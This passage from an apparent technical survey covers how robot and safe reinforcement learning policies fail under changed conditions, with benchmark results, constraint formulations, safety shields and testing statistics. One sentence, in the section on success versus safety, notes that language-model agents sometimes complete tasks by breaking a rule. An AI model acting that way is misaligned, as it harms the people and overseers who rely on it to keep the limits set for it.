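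*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar test of π0.5, a successor to π0. The test replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and π0.5 still succeeded in 46.9% of runs, including 72.8% in the Long suite but only 10.8% in the Goal suite. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so a policy that always did the same task there would score 10%. In the other suites, the scene reveals much more about the task. Inferring the task from the scene is the same kind of shortcut that the robot took when it chose its action from the camera viewpoint.

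A small drop in performance is a good sign only when the changed factor shouldn't affect what the policy does. For example, changing the wallpaper shouldn't affect where a robot arm moves, but changing its target should.

Zhou and colleagues pursued this further with OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. They changed the objects' appearance and positions, the instruction and the surroundings, with 50 runs per task. To change the instruction, they either reworded it or asked for a different task made up of familiar actions and objects.

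New object appearances and reworded instructions had little effect. When the objects were moved, OpenVLA failed every time and π0 nearly every time, while π0.5 averaged 38% success in Goal, its best suite. All three failed almost every run when asked for a different task. In one demonstration, the experimenters replaced the target object, moved it, removed it or scrambled the instruction, and the arm made nearly the same movements each time.

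π0.5 averaged 38% success because it succeeded in 88% to 98% of runs on four of the ten tasks and never succeeded on the other six. Moving the bowl ruined performance on some tasks and barely affected it on others, so even "the objects moved" is too broad a description of where this policy fails.

Changing the surroundings produced less consistent results. OpenVLA performed almost perfectly in the Goal suite but failed every run in the Object suite. Later tests often leave this factor out. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does so because the factor is unstable.

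*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark that shows more clearly how far each test is from training. Its three levels are conditions like those in training, new combinations of familiar elements, and conditions from a different domain. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 64.0% of runs with new spatial combinations but only 21.2% with new task combinations, even though each element was familiar on its own.

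### How newer policies do

Scores on *LIBERO-Plus* have risen a lot. CogACT2, a policy that Liang and colleagues released in November 2026, succeeds in 99.4% of ordinary LIBERO runs and 94.6% of LIBERO-Plus runs, which change the conditions. They pretrained it on about 9,800 hours of robot recordings, along with still images and videos of human hands, then trained it on LIBERO demonstrations that had none of these changes. It succeeds in 93.0% of runs with new starting poses and 91.1% with new camera views, so this type of policy isn't inherently sensitive to either change.

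Other policies are vulnerable to quite different changes. The first three below have nearly the same overall benchmark score. OpenVLA-OFT's numbers differ slightly from those above because the final benchmark uses a filtered set of tasks. The Leap-VLA results come from *Leap-VLA* (2026), and the OpenWAM-α results come from the comparison by Liang and colleagues.

| Changed factor | OpenVLA-OFT | Leap-VLA | OpenWAM-α | CogACT2 |
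|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 56.4% | 77.2% | 33.8% | 91.1% |
| Starting pose | 31.9% | 68.4% | 76.1% | 93.0% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 53.5% | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Background | 93.3% | 55.6% | 87.1% | 99.4% |
| Image quality | 75.8% | 82.6% | 39.8% | 95.9% |
| All seven factors | 69.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 94.6% |

Total scores give an operator almost no basis for choosing between the first three policies, although one struggles with a new starting pose, another with changed lighting and the third with a moved camera. On average, changes in camera view and starting pose hurt the ten policies in the original study most, but this isn't a rule for all policies.

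Progress on LIBERO-PRO has been much slower. CogACT2 scores 98.9% with reworded instructions and 87.7% with restyled objects, but 32.7% with moved objects and 33.5% with new tasks. These are the best scores among the twelve policies that Liang and colleagues compare, and seven of the twelve score below 10% with moved objects.

A different approach did better on new tasks. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained a general reasoning model by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. The model reasons in text before each movement. It succeeded in 57.4% of LIBERO-PRO's new-task runs, compared with 0.75% for π0.5. It did worse on the ordinary tasks, succeeding 74.4% of the time, compared with about 97% for π0.5.

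The comparison with π0.5 needs some caution. Tang and colleagues took the 0.75% from the original LIBERO-PRO results, whereas Liang and colleagues list π0.5 at 25.3% for the same type of change, presumably because the trained copies or benchmark versions differed. The reasoning model outperforms π0.5 on either figure, but gaps of a few points between policies from different papers mean little.

Policies can still collapse when several factors change at once. For RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, Liang and colleagues list results for a policy called Fast-WAM. When trained only on clean scenes, it succeeded in 77.8% of runs in clean scenes and 1.9% in scenes with randomised clutter, textures, lighting, table height and instructions. When trained on the clean demonstrations plus ten times as many randomised ones, it succeeded in 91.8% of runs in the randomised scenes. CogACT2 fell less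 with clean training, from 90.4% to 74.0% on average, but the drop varied widely between tasks. It lifted a pot in every clean run but only 43% of randomised ones, and it grabbed a roller every time in both.

### Changes to the robot itself

Robots also change as they age or move to another site. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the LIBERO tasks the same and altered the simulated robot in eleven ways, including a bumped camera, poor calibration, a different control rate and worn gripper pads. They tested each change at five sizes, with 500 runs per condition. To rule out impossible tests, they checked that in every condition at least one tested policy, or a controller that knew about the fault, could succeed.

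At the middle size, moving the scene camera reduced average success from 93% to 45%. Adding noise to the arm position that the robot reports to the policy had no effect. But adding the same noise to the controller, which moves the arm, reduced success in one suite from 96% to 47% at 2 cm. The policies seem to locate the arm from camera images, so errors in the reported position matter little unless they make the arm move wrongly.

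Training on visual changes didn't help with faults that the camera can't see. Cui and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on changes like those in *LIBERO-Plus*. It did better than the original model when the scene camera moved (79% against 59%) and when the camera turned or had a different field of view (92% against 87%), but stayed within about two points of it on everything else. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, likewise report that existing policies made robust to visual changes gain no robustness to other kinds of change.

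Performance also depends on how a policy's output specifies movement. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, and it still succeeded 97% of the time with a miscalibrated arm. Cui and colleagues suggest that X-VLA can keep correcting towards a fixed goal, whereas errors can build up in policies that output a series of small steps. But X-VLA scored only 30% when the scene camera moved.

### When two changes occur together

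The rainy-night policy showed an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether another is also present. To measure an interaction, a tester needs four success rates: $s_{00}$ with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ with one change each, and $s_{11}$ with both. There are two common ways to predict $s_{11}$ if the changes don't interact:

$$s_{11} = s_{10} + s_{01} - s_{00} \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

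The additive formula assumes that each change always lowers the success rate by the same number of points, while the multiplicative formula assumes that each change always removes the same fraction of the remaining successes. Whether a study finds an interaction between changes can therefore depend on which formula it uses.

*LIBERO-Plus* tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six factors, with 2,000 runs per pair. The success rate was 57.3% with new camera views alone and 85.8% with new backgrounds alone. If we take 97.1% as the rate without changes, the additive formula predicts 46.0% for the two together and the multiplicative formula predicts 50.6%. The actual rate was 37.7%, lower than both predictions.

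All 15 pairs did worse than the multiplicative prediction, but only seven did worse than the additive one. The largest shortfall from the additive prediction was about nine points, for background and image noise. For camera view and starting pose, the separate drops add up to slightly more than 97.1 points, so the combined drop could not have exceeded their sum. The paper's significance test, which uses the multiplicative prediction, detected interactions in 12 of the 15 pairs at the 5% level, or in five after a standard correction for running 15 tests.

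None of these pairs differs from the predictions by nearly as much as the rainy-night example, where both formulas predict 99% and the actual rate is 10%. But each result averages over many tasks and sizes of change, so any of them could mask a narrow combination that always fails.

Combined changes can also be less harmful than single ones. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving policies in simulation on five factors: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained each policy in particular conditions, then changed one, two or three factors. They ran 100 drives of under seven seconds for each condition.

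On average across the policies, moving from countryside to city lowered success by 31%, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10%, and rain lowered it by 7%. Making both changes, to city and to night, lowered it by 29%, less than either change alone.

For one policy, two changes together did less harm than one of them alone. This policy had the best average across changed conditions. It used image features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model, and had trained on dry summer days in the countryside. It succeeded in 92.1% of countryside drives at night and 60.6% of city drives by day. If the two drops added up, it would succeed in about 53% of city drives at night, but it succeeded in 84.8%. It also did better in the city in rain (80.7%) than in dry weather. Testing only the most heavily changed conditions would miss the one where it did worst, a dry city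 street by day.

Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may make important edges easier to see at night. Another possible explanation is that the day and night drives use different streets, since their simulator builds its scenes from real recordings.

A change of season and a change from day to night together seemed to lower success by more than the sum of their separate effects, which the paper calls strongly super-additive. Going from spring to summer and from day to night lowered success by 81%. Night alone lowered it by 31% and going from summer to spring by 15%, a total of 46%. However, the 81% comes from a policy trained on spring, while the 15% comes from policies trained on summer. The spring-trained policy was also weaker in general, so part of the 81% may reflect the policy rather than an interaction between season and darkness.

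Adding more changes did not always lower the success rate. The BLIP-2 policy's average success rate was 89% with one change, 88% with two and 90% with three. The success rate of a smaller policy trained without pretrained features fell from 63% to 56% and then 49%.

### Covering the combinations with few tests

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, aims for less. It makes sure that every combination of settings for any $t$ factors appears in at least one run. With $t = 2$, four runs are enough for three factors:

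| Run | Weather | Light | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Light |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Heavy |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Heavy |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Light |

Any two columns contain all four possible combinations of settings. Run 4 includes the rainy night that changing one factor at a time misses. The method saves runs because each run tests three combinations at once, out of 12 in total (three pairs of factors, with four combinations each).

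Each run tests many combinations of settings at once, so far fewer runs are needed than there are combinations. Ten factors with two settings each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has four combinations of settings, for a total of 180. Each run covers 45 of these, and six well-chosen runs cover them all. For groups of three factors, there are 960 combinations. Each run covers 120 of them, and 13 well-chosen runs are enough.

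Evidence from ordinary software suggests this is worthwhile. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined how many conditions had to coincide to trigger known failures. In a NASA database system, about two-thirds of the failures needed only one condition, 93% needed at most two and 98% at most three. No failure in any of the systems compared needed more than six.

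Learned policies may not follow the same pattern, and they are harder to test this way. A software bug usually appears every time its conditions are met, but a policy can succeed by luck under conditions that usually make it fail, so testers need to repeat each run. Strong single factors also hide interactions. OpenVLA-OFT fails in about 60% of runs when the arm starts in a new pose, and a typical two-way design would use a new pose in around half of its runs. Those failures could easily obscure the ones caused by a rarer pair of conditions. A tester can address this by fixing the starting pose before varying the other factors.

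Continuous factors cause another problem, because the tester must choose a few values to represent them. In WorldFailBench, moving a cup from 20 to 24 cm reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. A test design that covered every pair of chosen settings would still miss this failure if its only cup position were 20 cm.

### How the choice of test affects the answer

Researchers choose which factors to test in all these studies, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of policies without either ranking being wrong. Guo and colleagues tested 17 changes to actions, instructions, surroundings and observations. They found that policies were most fragile to disturbances in their actions and that π0 was the most robust policy. In *LIBERO-Plus*, which doesn't disturb actions, π0 succeeded in less than 7% of runs with a new starting pose and had a lower total score than OpenVLA-OFT.

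Experimenters also choose how large to make each change. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the average success rate across all eleven hardware changes was 91% at the smallest size and 51% at the largest. At the middle size, changing the camera position reduced success the most. But there is no natural way to match a camera's movement in degrees to a percentage error in the strength of the arm's commands, so a factor can rank worst simply because the experimenter changed it more.

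Changes with similar names can be very different. CogACT2 scores 90.2% for new object layouts in LIBERO-Plus, which mixes extra objects with shifts of the target, and 32.7% for new positions in LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects to different parts of the scene. Zhou and colleagues also varied how far objects moved. OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero success once objects had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 kept some success up to 0.4. Scores at several distances are more useful than a single score because an operator can compare them with how far objects move in practice.

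The total score on *LIBERO-Plus* also depends on which tasks the benchmark kept. The benchmark started with 14,000 changed tasks, removed those that all or most of the tested policies could solve, and balanced the rest, leaving 10,030. This selection makes differences between policies easier to see, but the failure rate no longer estimates how often a policy would fail under a typical change. Policies are usually run only once per changed task, so the results give very little information about $s(x)$ for any particular condition $x$.

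The tests also don't follow the distribution of conditions in operation. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 80.0% of 10,030 tests overall, with 94.9% under new lighting, 94.1% with new backgrounds and 60.8% from new starting poses. In a factory that bolts down the camera and always returns the arm to the same pose, lighting and background might be the only factors that change, and the policy would succeed in about 94% of such tests. If the arm started each job wherever the last one ended, 60.8% would be a better estimate of the success rate.

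## Do policies keep their constraints when conditions change?

Most of the robot benchmarks above record whether the arm finished its task, but not whether it hit the shelf on the way. Safe reinforcement learning trains policies to earn reward while obeying constraints. It usually does this by limiting average constraint violation, but this average, like an average success rate, can hide conditions under which the policy does badly.

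### A limit on average cost

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the policy earns a reward $r_t$ and incurs a cost $c_t$, for example 1 for every step it spends too close to an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

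where $d$ is the cost limit and $\gamma$, usually just below 1, gives later steps slightly less weight. The expectation averages over everything that varies in training, including the condition $x$.

Many algorithms handle the limit by subtracting a penalty from the return. The penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds $d$. The algorithms raise $\lambda$ while the average is over the limit and lower it towards zero while it is under. Once the average is low enough, the training objective does not reward making the policy safer in any particular condition.

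Suppose $d = 25$, and a policy has a cost of 10 in 95% of conditions and 250 in the other 5%. Its average cost is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 250 = 22, so it passes, even though its cost is ten times the limit in one condition out of twenty. In general, if a region has mass $m$ and the cost elsewhere is $c_{\text{out}}$, the policy can pass with a cost inside the region as high as

$$\frac{d-(1-m)\,c_{\text{out}}}{m}.$$

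A limit on average cost allows a policy to incur higher costs in rarer regions. If the limit is 25 and the policy averages 10 elsewhere, it can average up to 310 in a region with 5% of the probability mass, or 1,510 in one with 1%.

Policies often exceed even the average limit. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) used a budget of 25 for a set of industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power plants and storing energy. Nearly all the problems were deterministic, and the conditions didn't change between training and testing. None of the eight algorithms met the budget in more than five problems, and two met it in only one. Breaking a constraint under new conditions is therefore evidence of fragility only if the policy kept that constraint under the old ones.

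### Stricter limits

The table compares several ways to tighten the limit, using the same policy for each. Here $C$ is the total cost of a run, without discounting. The calculations assume that all runs under the same condition have the same total cost and that each unsafe step costs 1.

| What the limit applies to | Requirement | Result for the example policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ | Passes with 22 |
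| Average cost in each condition | $\mathbb{E}[C \mid x] \le 25$ for every $x$ | Fails in 5% of conditions |
| Probability of a costly run | $\Pr(C > 25) \le \delta$ | Passes only if $\delta$ is at least 5% |
| Every step | $c_t = 0$ for every $t$ | Fails in every condition |

Setting a limit for each condition reveals the bad 5%, but the limit still applies to an average over runs. If one run in ten under some condition has a constraint cost of 250 and the rest have zero, the average for that condition is exactly 25 and the policy passes.

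*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues for limiting the probability of a costly run instead of the average cost. It compares two paths, one of which has the lower average cost but a longer tail of very costly runs. A limit on the average favours that path, while a limit on the probability can rule it out. But if the probability is averaged over all conditions, a policy can still break the constraint every time in any region with a mass below $\delta$. To prevent that, the probability has to be limited under each condition, as the ceiling on $v(x)$ does.

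In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) relate a policy's average cost to the probability that a run contains an unsafe step. Any run with an unsafe step has a cost of at least 1, so an average cost of at most 0.01 means that at most 1% of runs contain one. The reverse doesn't hold, because a policy that spends 100 steps in an unsafe state in 0.5% of its runs meets the 1% limit but has an average cost of 0.5. With an average-cost budget of 25, a policy could take 25 unsafe steps in every run and stay within the budget.

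One reason not to always limit the probability of a violation is that this kind of constraint is hard to train on. When Mestres and colleagues tried it, learning tended to stall, possibly because a single pass or fail per run gives the policy little to learn from. They used an average cost in their robot experiments instead.

### Changing the physics

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian et al., 2020) tested whether learned policies keep their constraints when the test environment differs from the training one. The DeepMind researchers had found no earlier work on this question. They trained policies for simulated robots and for a cart that balances a pole, and the policies learned to do their tasks while keeping their average cost within a limit. The researchers then changed the physics, for example by lengthening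 the pole or the robot's torso. As the changes grew, returns fell and costs rose further above the limit.

They also trained policies for the worst case, using three altered versions of each environment, and tested the policies on nine or ten other versions. They trained some for worst-case return, some for worst-case cost and some for both. The table gives averages over six tasks for policies built on D4PG, one of their two learning algorithms.

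| What training made robust | Return | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 |
| Constraint only | 684 | 0.11 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 |

Making the return robust hardly improved constraint compliance. With the other algorithm, the return rose from 599 to 686 but the overshoot stayed at 0.19. Measured by return alone, the policy would have seemed to cope better with new conditions.

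Even the best result in the table is far from safe. In the four tasks the paper looks at most closely, the limit was 0.1 or 0.115, so an overshoot of 0.10 means a cost roughly double the limit. Mankowitz and colleagues also found that, in one task, the policies with a robust constraint kept their cost so far below the limit that they may have been needlessly cautious.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how much the probability of violating a constraint can rise as conditions drift. If that probability is $\alpha$ under the original condition, it is at most $\alpha + L\Delta$ after a shift of size $\Delta$, where $L$ measures how sensitive safety is to the change. The bound assumes that the dynamics and the cost vary smoothly. Near a physical threshold, $L$ can be so large that the bound is useless. For example, if a robot goes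 from never slipping to always slipping when friction drops by 0.01, $L$ must be at least 100, and the bound reaches 1 for any shift of 0.01 or more.

### One training patient, nine new ones

The most detailed test of whether constraints carry over to new conditions comes from simulated diabetes care. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies that recommend an insulin dose and an amount of carbohydrate every five minutes. The condition $x$ is the patient, which the policy can't observe directly. The policy sees glucose readings, recent doses and meals, but not how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how fast the body absorbs it.

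The simulator covers three forms of diabetes (type 1, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups, which makes nine cohorts. For each cohort, Kwon and colleagues used eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to each train a policy on a single patient in one-day episodes. They then tested each policy on nine other patients for seven days. They measured time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a risk index that grows as glucose gets too low or too high.

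| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
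| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Kwon and colleagues use a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as safety targets. Seven of the eight algorithms met both on the training patient, and none met either on the new patients. The longer test probably didn't cause the failures, because the paper also reports seven-day results for the training patients.

The exception is PCPO, which did badly even on the patient it trained on. Kwon and colleagues call this a training failure. PCPO also has the smallest gap between its training patient and new patients, so ranking the algorithms by that gap alone would put the worst one first.

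Training on one patient makes the test very hard. The policy gets no information about how patients differ, and meeting a cost limit for one patient doesn't guarantee meeting it for others. Kwon and colleagues chose this design because data on individual patients is scarce, which is a fair reason. But the experiment can't show that safe reinforcement learning would fail in the same way after training on fifty varied patients, and it includes no comparison run with even two or three.

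The averages also don't show whether these policies are conditionally fragile. CPO's time in range fell by 10.6 points on average. Within a cohort, all nine new patients could have lost about ten points, or two could have lost about 47 points each and the other seven nothing. The first case would be a general decline, while the second would be a fragile region that might be describable in terms of insulin sensitivity. The paper reports spreads between training seeds, not between patients, so they don't show which case occurred.

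Time in range also mixes task success with safety. A patient can be out of range because glucose is too high or too low, and low glucose is the more acute danger.

### Checking actions before they happen

Kwon and colleagues' remedy is a shield, a separate program that checks a policy's proposed actions while it runs and steers it away from unsafe ones. The policy itself doesn't change. Their shield works in four steps:

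1. It takes the insulin doses that the policy rates most highly and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. A learned model, adjusted to the patient's recent data, forecasts glucose for each pair, over up to two hours.
3. If the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield makes that action much less likely. The smallest penalty it uses divides the action's odds by about 150.
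4. If glucose is already below 60, the shield pushes the policy to recommend emergency carbohydrates and no insulin, whatever the forecast.

The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the medical limit of 70. Suppose, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the model never overestimates glucose by more than 10 during the forecast. Then, if the forecast stays at 80 or above, the true level stays at 70 or above with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

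The guarantee depends on that assumption. Kwon and colleagues justify the margin by a typical forecast error of about 4.4 mg/dL, but their breakdown by cohort shows much larger errors, with a mean absolute error of 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, 20 for children with type 2 and a pump, and 16 for adolescents with type 1. For these groups, $\alpha$ could be so large that the theorem, though true, would be of little use. The theorem also covers only one forecast at a time. A week contains 84 two-hour periods, so even with $\alpha = 1\%$ in each, the chance that glucose drops too low at some point in the week could be as high as 84%. The forecast check is also switched off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where Kwon and colleagues found that it overreacted to noise.

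The shield helped a lot when the policy was already decent. For type 2 patients with a pump, it raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 percentage points to 95.1% and PPO-Lag's by 14.2 points to 93.0%. It did little for PCPO, because the shield mostly chooses among actions that the policy proposes.

Results were mixed for type 2 patients without a pump. CRPO gained 11.8 points, but TRPO-Lag only 0.7 and RCPO 0.9. The coefficient of variation of glucose (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) also rose by 5.5 points for TRPO-Lag, 5.0 for RCPO and 4.4 for PPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues suggest that emergency meals cause sudden rises in glucose, and that this is an acceptable trade-off. The event rates are consistent with that explanation. With TRPO-Lag, the rate of low-glucose events fell from 20.8% to 14.0%, while the rate of high-glucose events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%.

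A simpler shield with fixed rules, modelled on commercial insulin pumps, had a larger trade-off. In type 1 patients treated by PPO-Lag, it cut low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and the risk index from 5.5 to 9.4. Whether a shield repairs a policy therefore depends on which constraints the tester specifies. If the only constraint were that glucose must not fall below 70, this shield would be better than the forecasting one, which left low-glucose events at 4.0%.

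### A shield that learns the new physics

Like the policy, a fixed forecasting model can go wrong when conditions change after training. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) built a shield that estimates the current dynamics from the robot's latest movements. It also sets its safety margin from its recent forecast errors, with the target of covering the next error 98% of the time.

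They tested it on simulated robots that had to reach targets, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles without breaking a safety rule. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between 0.3 and 1.7 in training. In testing, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and there were more obstacles. The cost limit was zero. If costs can't be negative, the average can be zero only when every run has zero cost, so a policy that breaks the rule only in rare conditions still exceeds the limit.

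None of the ordinary methods handled the test well. CPO and Saute (which gives the policy a running safety budget) kept violations low but earned poor returns. Results for the others varied widely, even though they had the true values of the hidden factors. The new shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, had few violations and still earned good returns. Because the test changed the physics and added obstacles at the same time, it doesn't show how much of the other methods' poor performance came from the physics.

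This shield's guarantee is also conditional. The long-run share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the chance that a forecast error exceeds the margin and $\bar\epsilon$ allows for moments when no safe action is available. With $\delta = 2\%$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0$, the bound permits a long-run average of 20 unsafe steps per 1,000. With the same $\delta$ and $\bar\epsilon = 10\%$, it rises to 11.8%. The paper warns of false confidence when people rely on such guarantees outside their assumptions.

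### When success and safety come apart

A run can end in four ways, since the policy either completes the task or fails, and either keeps the constraint or breaks it. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, reports enough to work out all four for OpenVLA-OFT:

| | Constraint kept | Constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 42% | 6% |
| Task failed | 37% | 15% |

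Each combination of task success and constraint compliance also occurs as a policy's typical behaviour. Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to copy a squatting motion without lowering its base below 0.4 metres, and it learned to do both. A humanoid trained for the same motion with ordinary reinforcement learning squatted well but went below that limit. CPO had few violations but made little progress under the altered physics. PCPO failed at the task and broke the constraints in the diabetes tests.

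Success with a violation is the hardest of these to notice. Most benchmarks measure success by whether the robot reached the goal, so a run that puts the cup on the shelf counts as a success even if the arm knocked over a bottle on the way. People also tend to investigate failures. In the OpenVLA-OFT results, someone who reviewed only the failed runs would find 15 of the 21 violations per 100 runs and miss the six in successful runs. Language-model agents also sometimes finish a task by breaking a rule.

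*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to existing robot benchmarks, without changing the tasks, to measure how often policies break safety limits. The checks flag events such as contact forces above 200 newtons, tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees, and moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their LIBERO tasks, yet between 18% and 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs did. Some of these violations are minor, but a 6-millimetre nudge counts as much as a heavy blow in these percentages, so the benchmark also scores how far each run exceeded the limit it broke most severely.

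A policy with a higher success rate can be less safe. GR00T-N1.7's success rate on the LIBERO tasks was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's, but only 72.0% of its runs were safe, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B. A low rate of unsafe successes can also be misleading. OpenVLA-7B had the lowest, at 10.8% of all runs, partly because many of its unsafe runs failed.

Simulator settings can hide constraint violations. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six policies that follow spoken-style directions, such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table", through simulated buildings. The usual simulator setting lets a robot that walks into a wall slide along it and carry on. With that setting, 38.5% to 56.8% of the successful runs included a collision. When obstacles blocked the robot instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

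They then added a simple guard that stops a robot before it walks into something and turns it towards a clear path. With blocking obstacles, the guard raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 points in the five policies they tried it on. With sliding, it raised the share of successes that were collision-free by 4.1 to 12.4 points but left the success rate unchanged. A developer who used the usual sliding setting and looked only at task scores would have concluded that the guard did nothing.

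## How much can random testing reveal?

The simplest way to look for a fragile region is to draw conditions at random from the operating distribution, run the policy once under each, and count the failures. The tester needs no theory about where the policy is weak. The share of failed runs is a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it may reveal very little about any one region.

### The chance of missing a region

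Suppose a region has mass $w$ and the policy fails in it with probability $q$. Each random run has a chance $wq$ of landing in the region and failing there, so the chance that $n$ runs show no such failure is

$$(1 - wq)^n.$$

For the policy that fails on rainy nights, $w$ = 1% and $q$ = 90%, so $wq$ is 0.9%. Twenty runs miss the problem 83% of the time, and 100 runs miss it 40% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on a rainy night requires 332 runs. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robot arms, reports that robotics papers most often use 10 to 20 runs.

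A single failure isn't enough to identify a region where the policy is fragile. The policy also fails in 1% of runs under other conditions, so 332 runs would produce about three failures on rainy nights and about three elsewhere. A tester with those six failures would have little reason to single out rainy nights. Twenty runs on rainy nights would be much more informative. If 18 failed, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate there would be roughly 70% to 97%. But random testing takes 2,000 runs to produce 20 rainy nights on average, and about 2,800 for a 95% chance of at least 20.

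### What a clean record proves

If the average failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 2,000 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below 0.15%.

The average is at least $wq$ for any region, so the failure rate inside a region of mass $w$ can be as high as $3/(nw)$. After 2,000 clean runs, that leaves a lot of room in small regions:

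| Mass of the region | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.15% | 100% |

A region with 0.15% of the probability mass accounts for 1,500 of every million trips a fleet makes, and the policy could fail on all of them.

Uesato and colleagues point out that showing a failure rate below $\varepsilon$ takes at least $1/\varepsilon$ runs, and three times as many for 95% confidence. In their hypothetical example, a car company that can accept one at-fault accident per 100 million miles would need to drive 300 million miles without an at-fault accident. Their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of 2,000 episodes would show no falls 98% of the time.

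Better statistics can reduce the number of runs needed, but often only for estimating average performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims for tight confidence intervals from a limited number of real-world runs. Those intervals are for a policy's mean performance over a distribution of environments, so they can be narrow even if the policy fails in a small region of that distribution.

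### Setting runs aside for each region

In stratified testing, the tester divides the conditions into regions and fixes a number of runs for each. If rainy nights make up 1% of conditions, testing them 20 times needs only 20 runs, instead of the roughly 2,000 needed with random testing. The tester can still estimate the overall success rate by weighting each region's result by its probability, if the probabilities are known.

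Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe number of runs per region. If $\hat s$ is the share of successes in $n$ independent runs and $s$ is the true success rate, then

$$\Pr(|\hat s - s| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 10 points at 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which takes 185 runs. With 1,000 regions, though, up to 50 such estimates could be off by more than 10 points by chance. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the tester can allow each estimate a 0.005% chance of missing by more than 10 points, which raises the requirement to 530 runs per region.

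Verifying a strict limit on violations takes more runs. The last column below shows how many violation-free runs each region needs before the tester can conclude, with 95% confidence for all regions together, that every region's violation rate is below 0.1%.

| Regions named in advance | Runs per region, success within 10 points | Total for success | Clean runs per region, violations below 0.1% |
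|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 5,300 |
| 100 | 415 | 41,500 | 7,600 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 | 9,900 |

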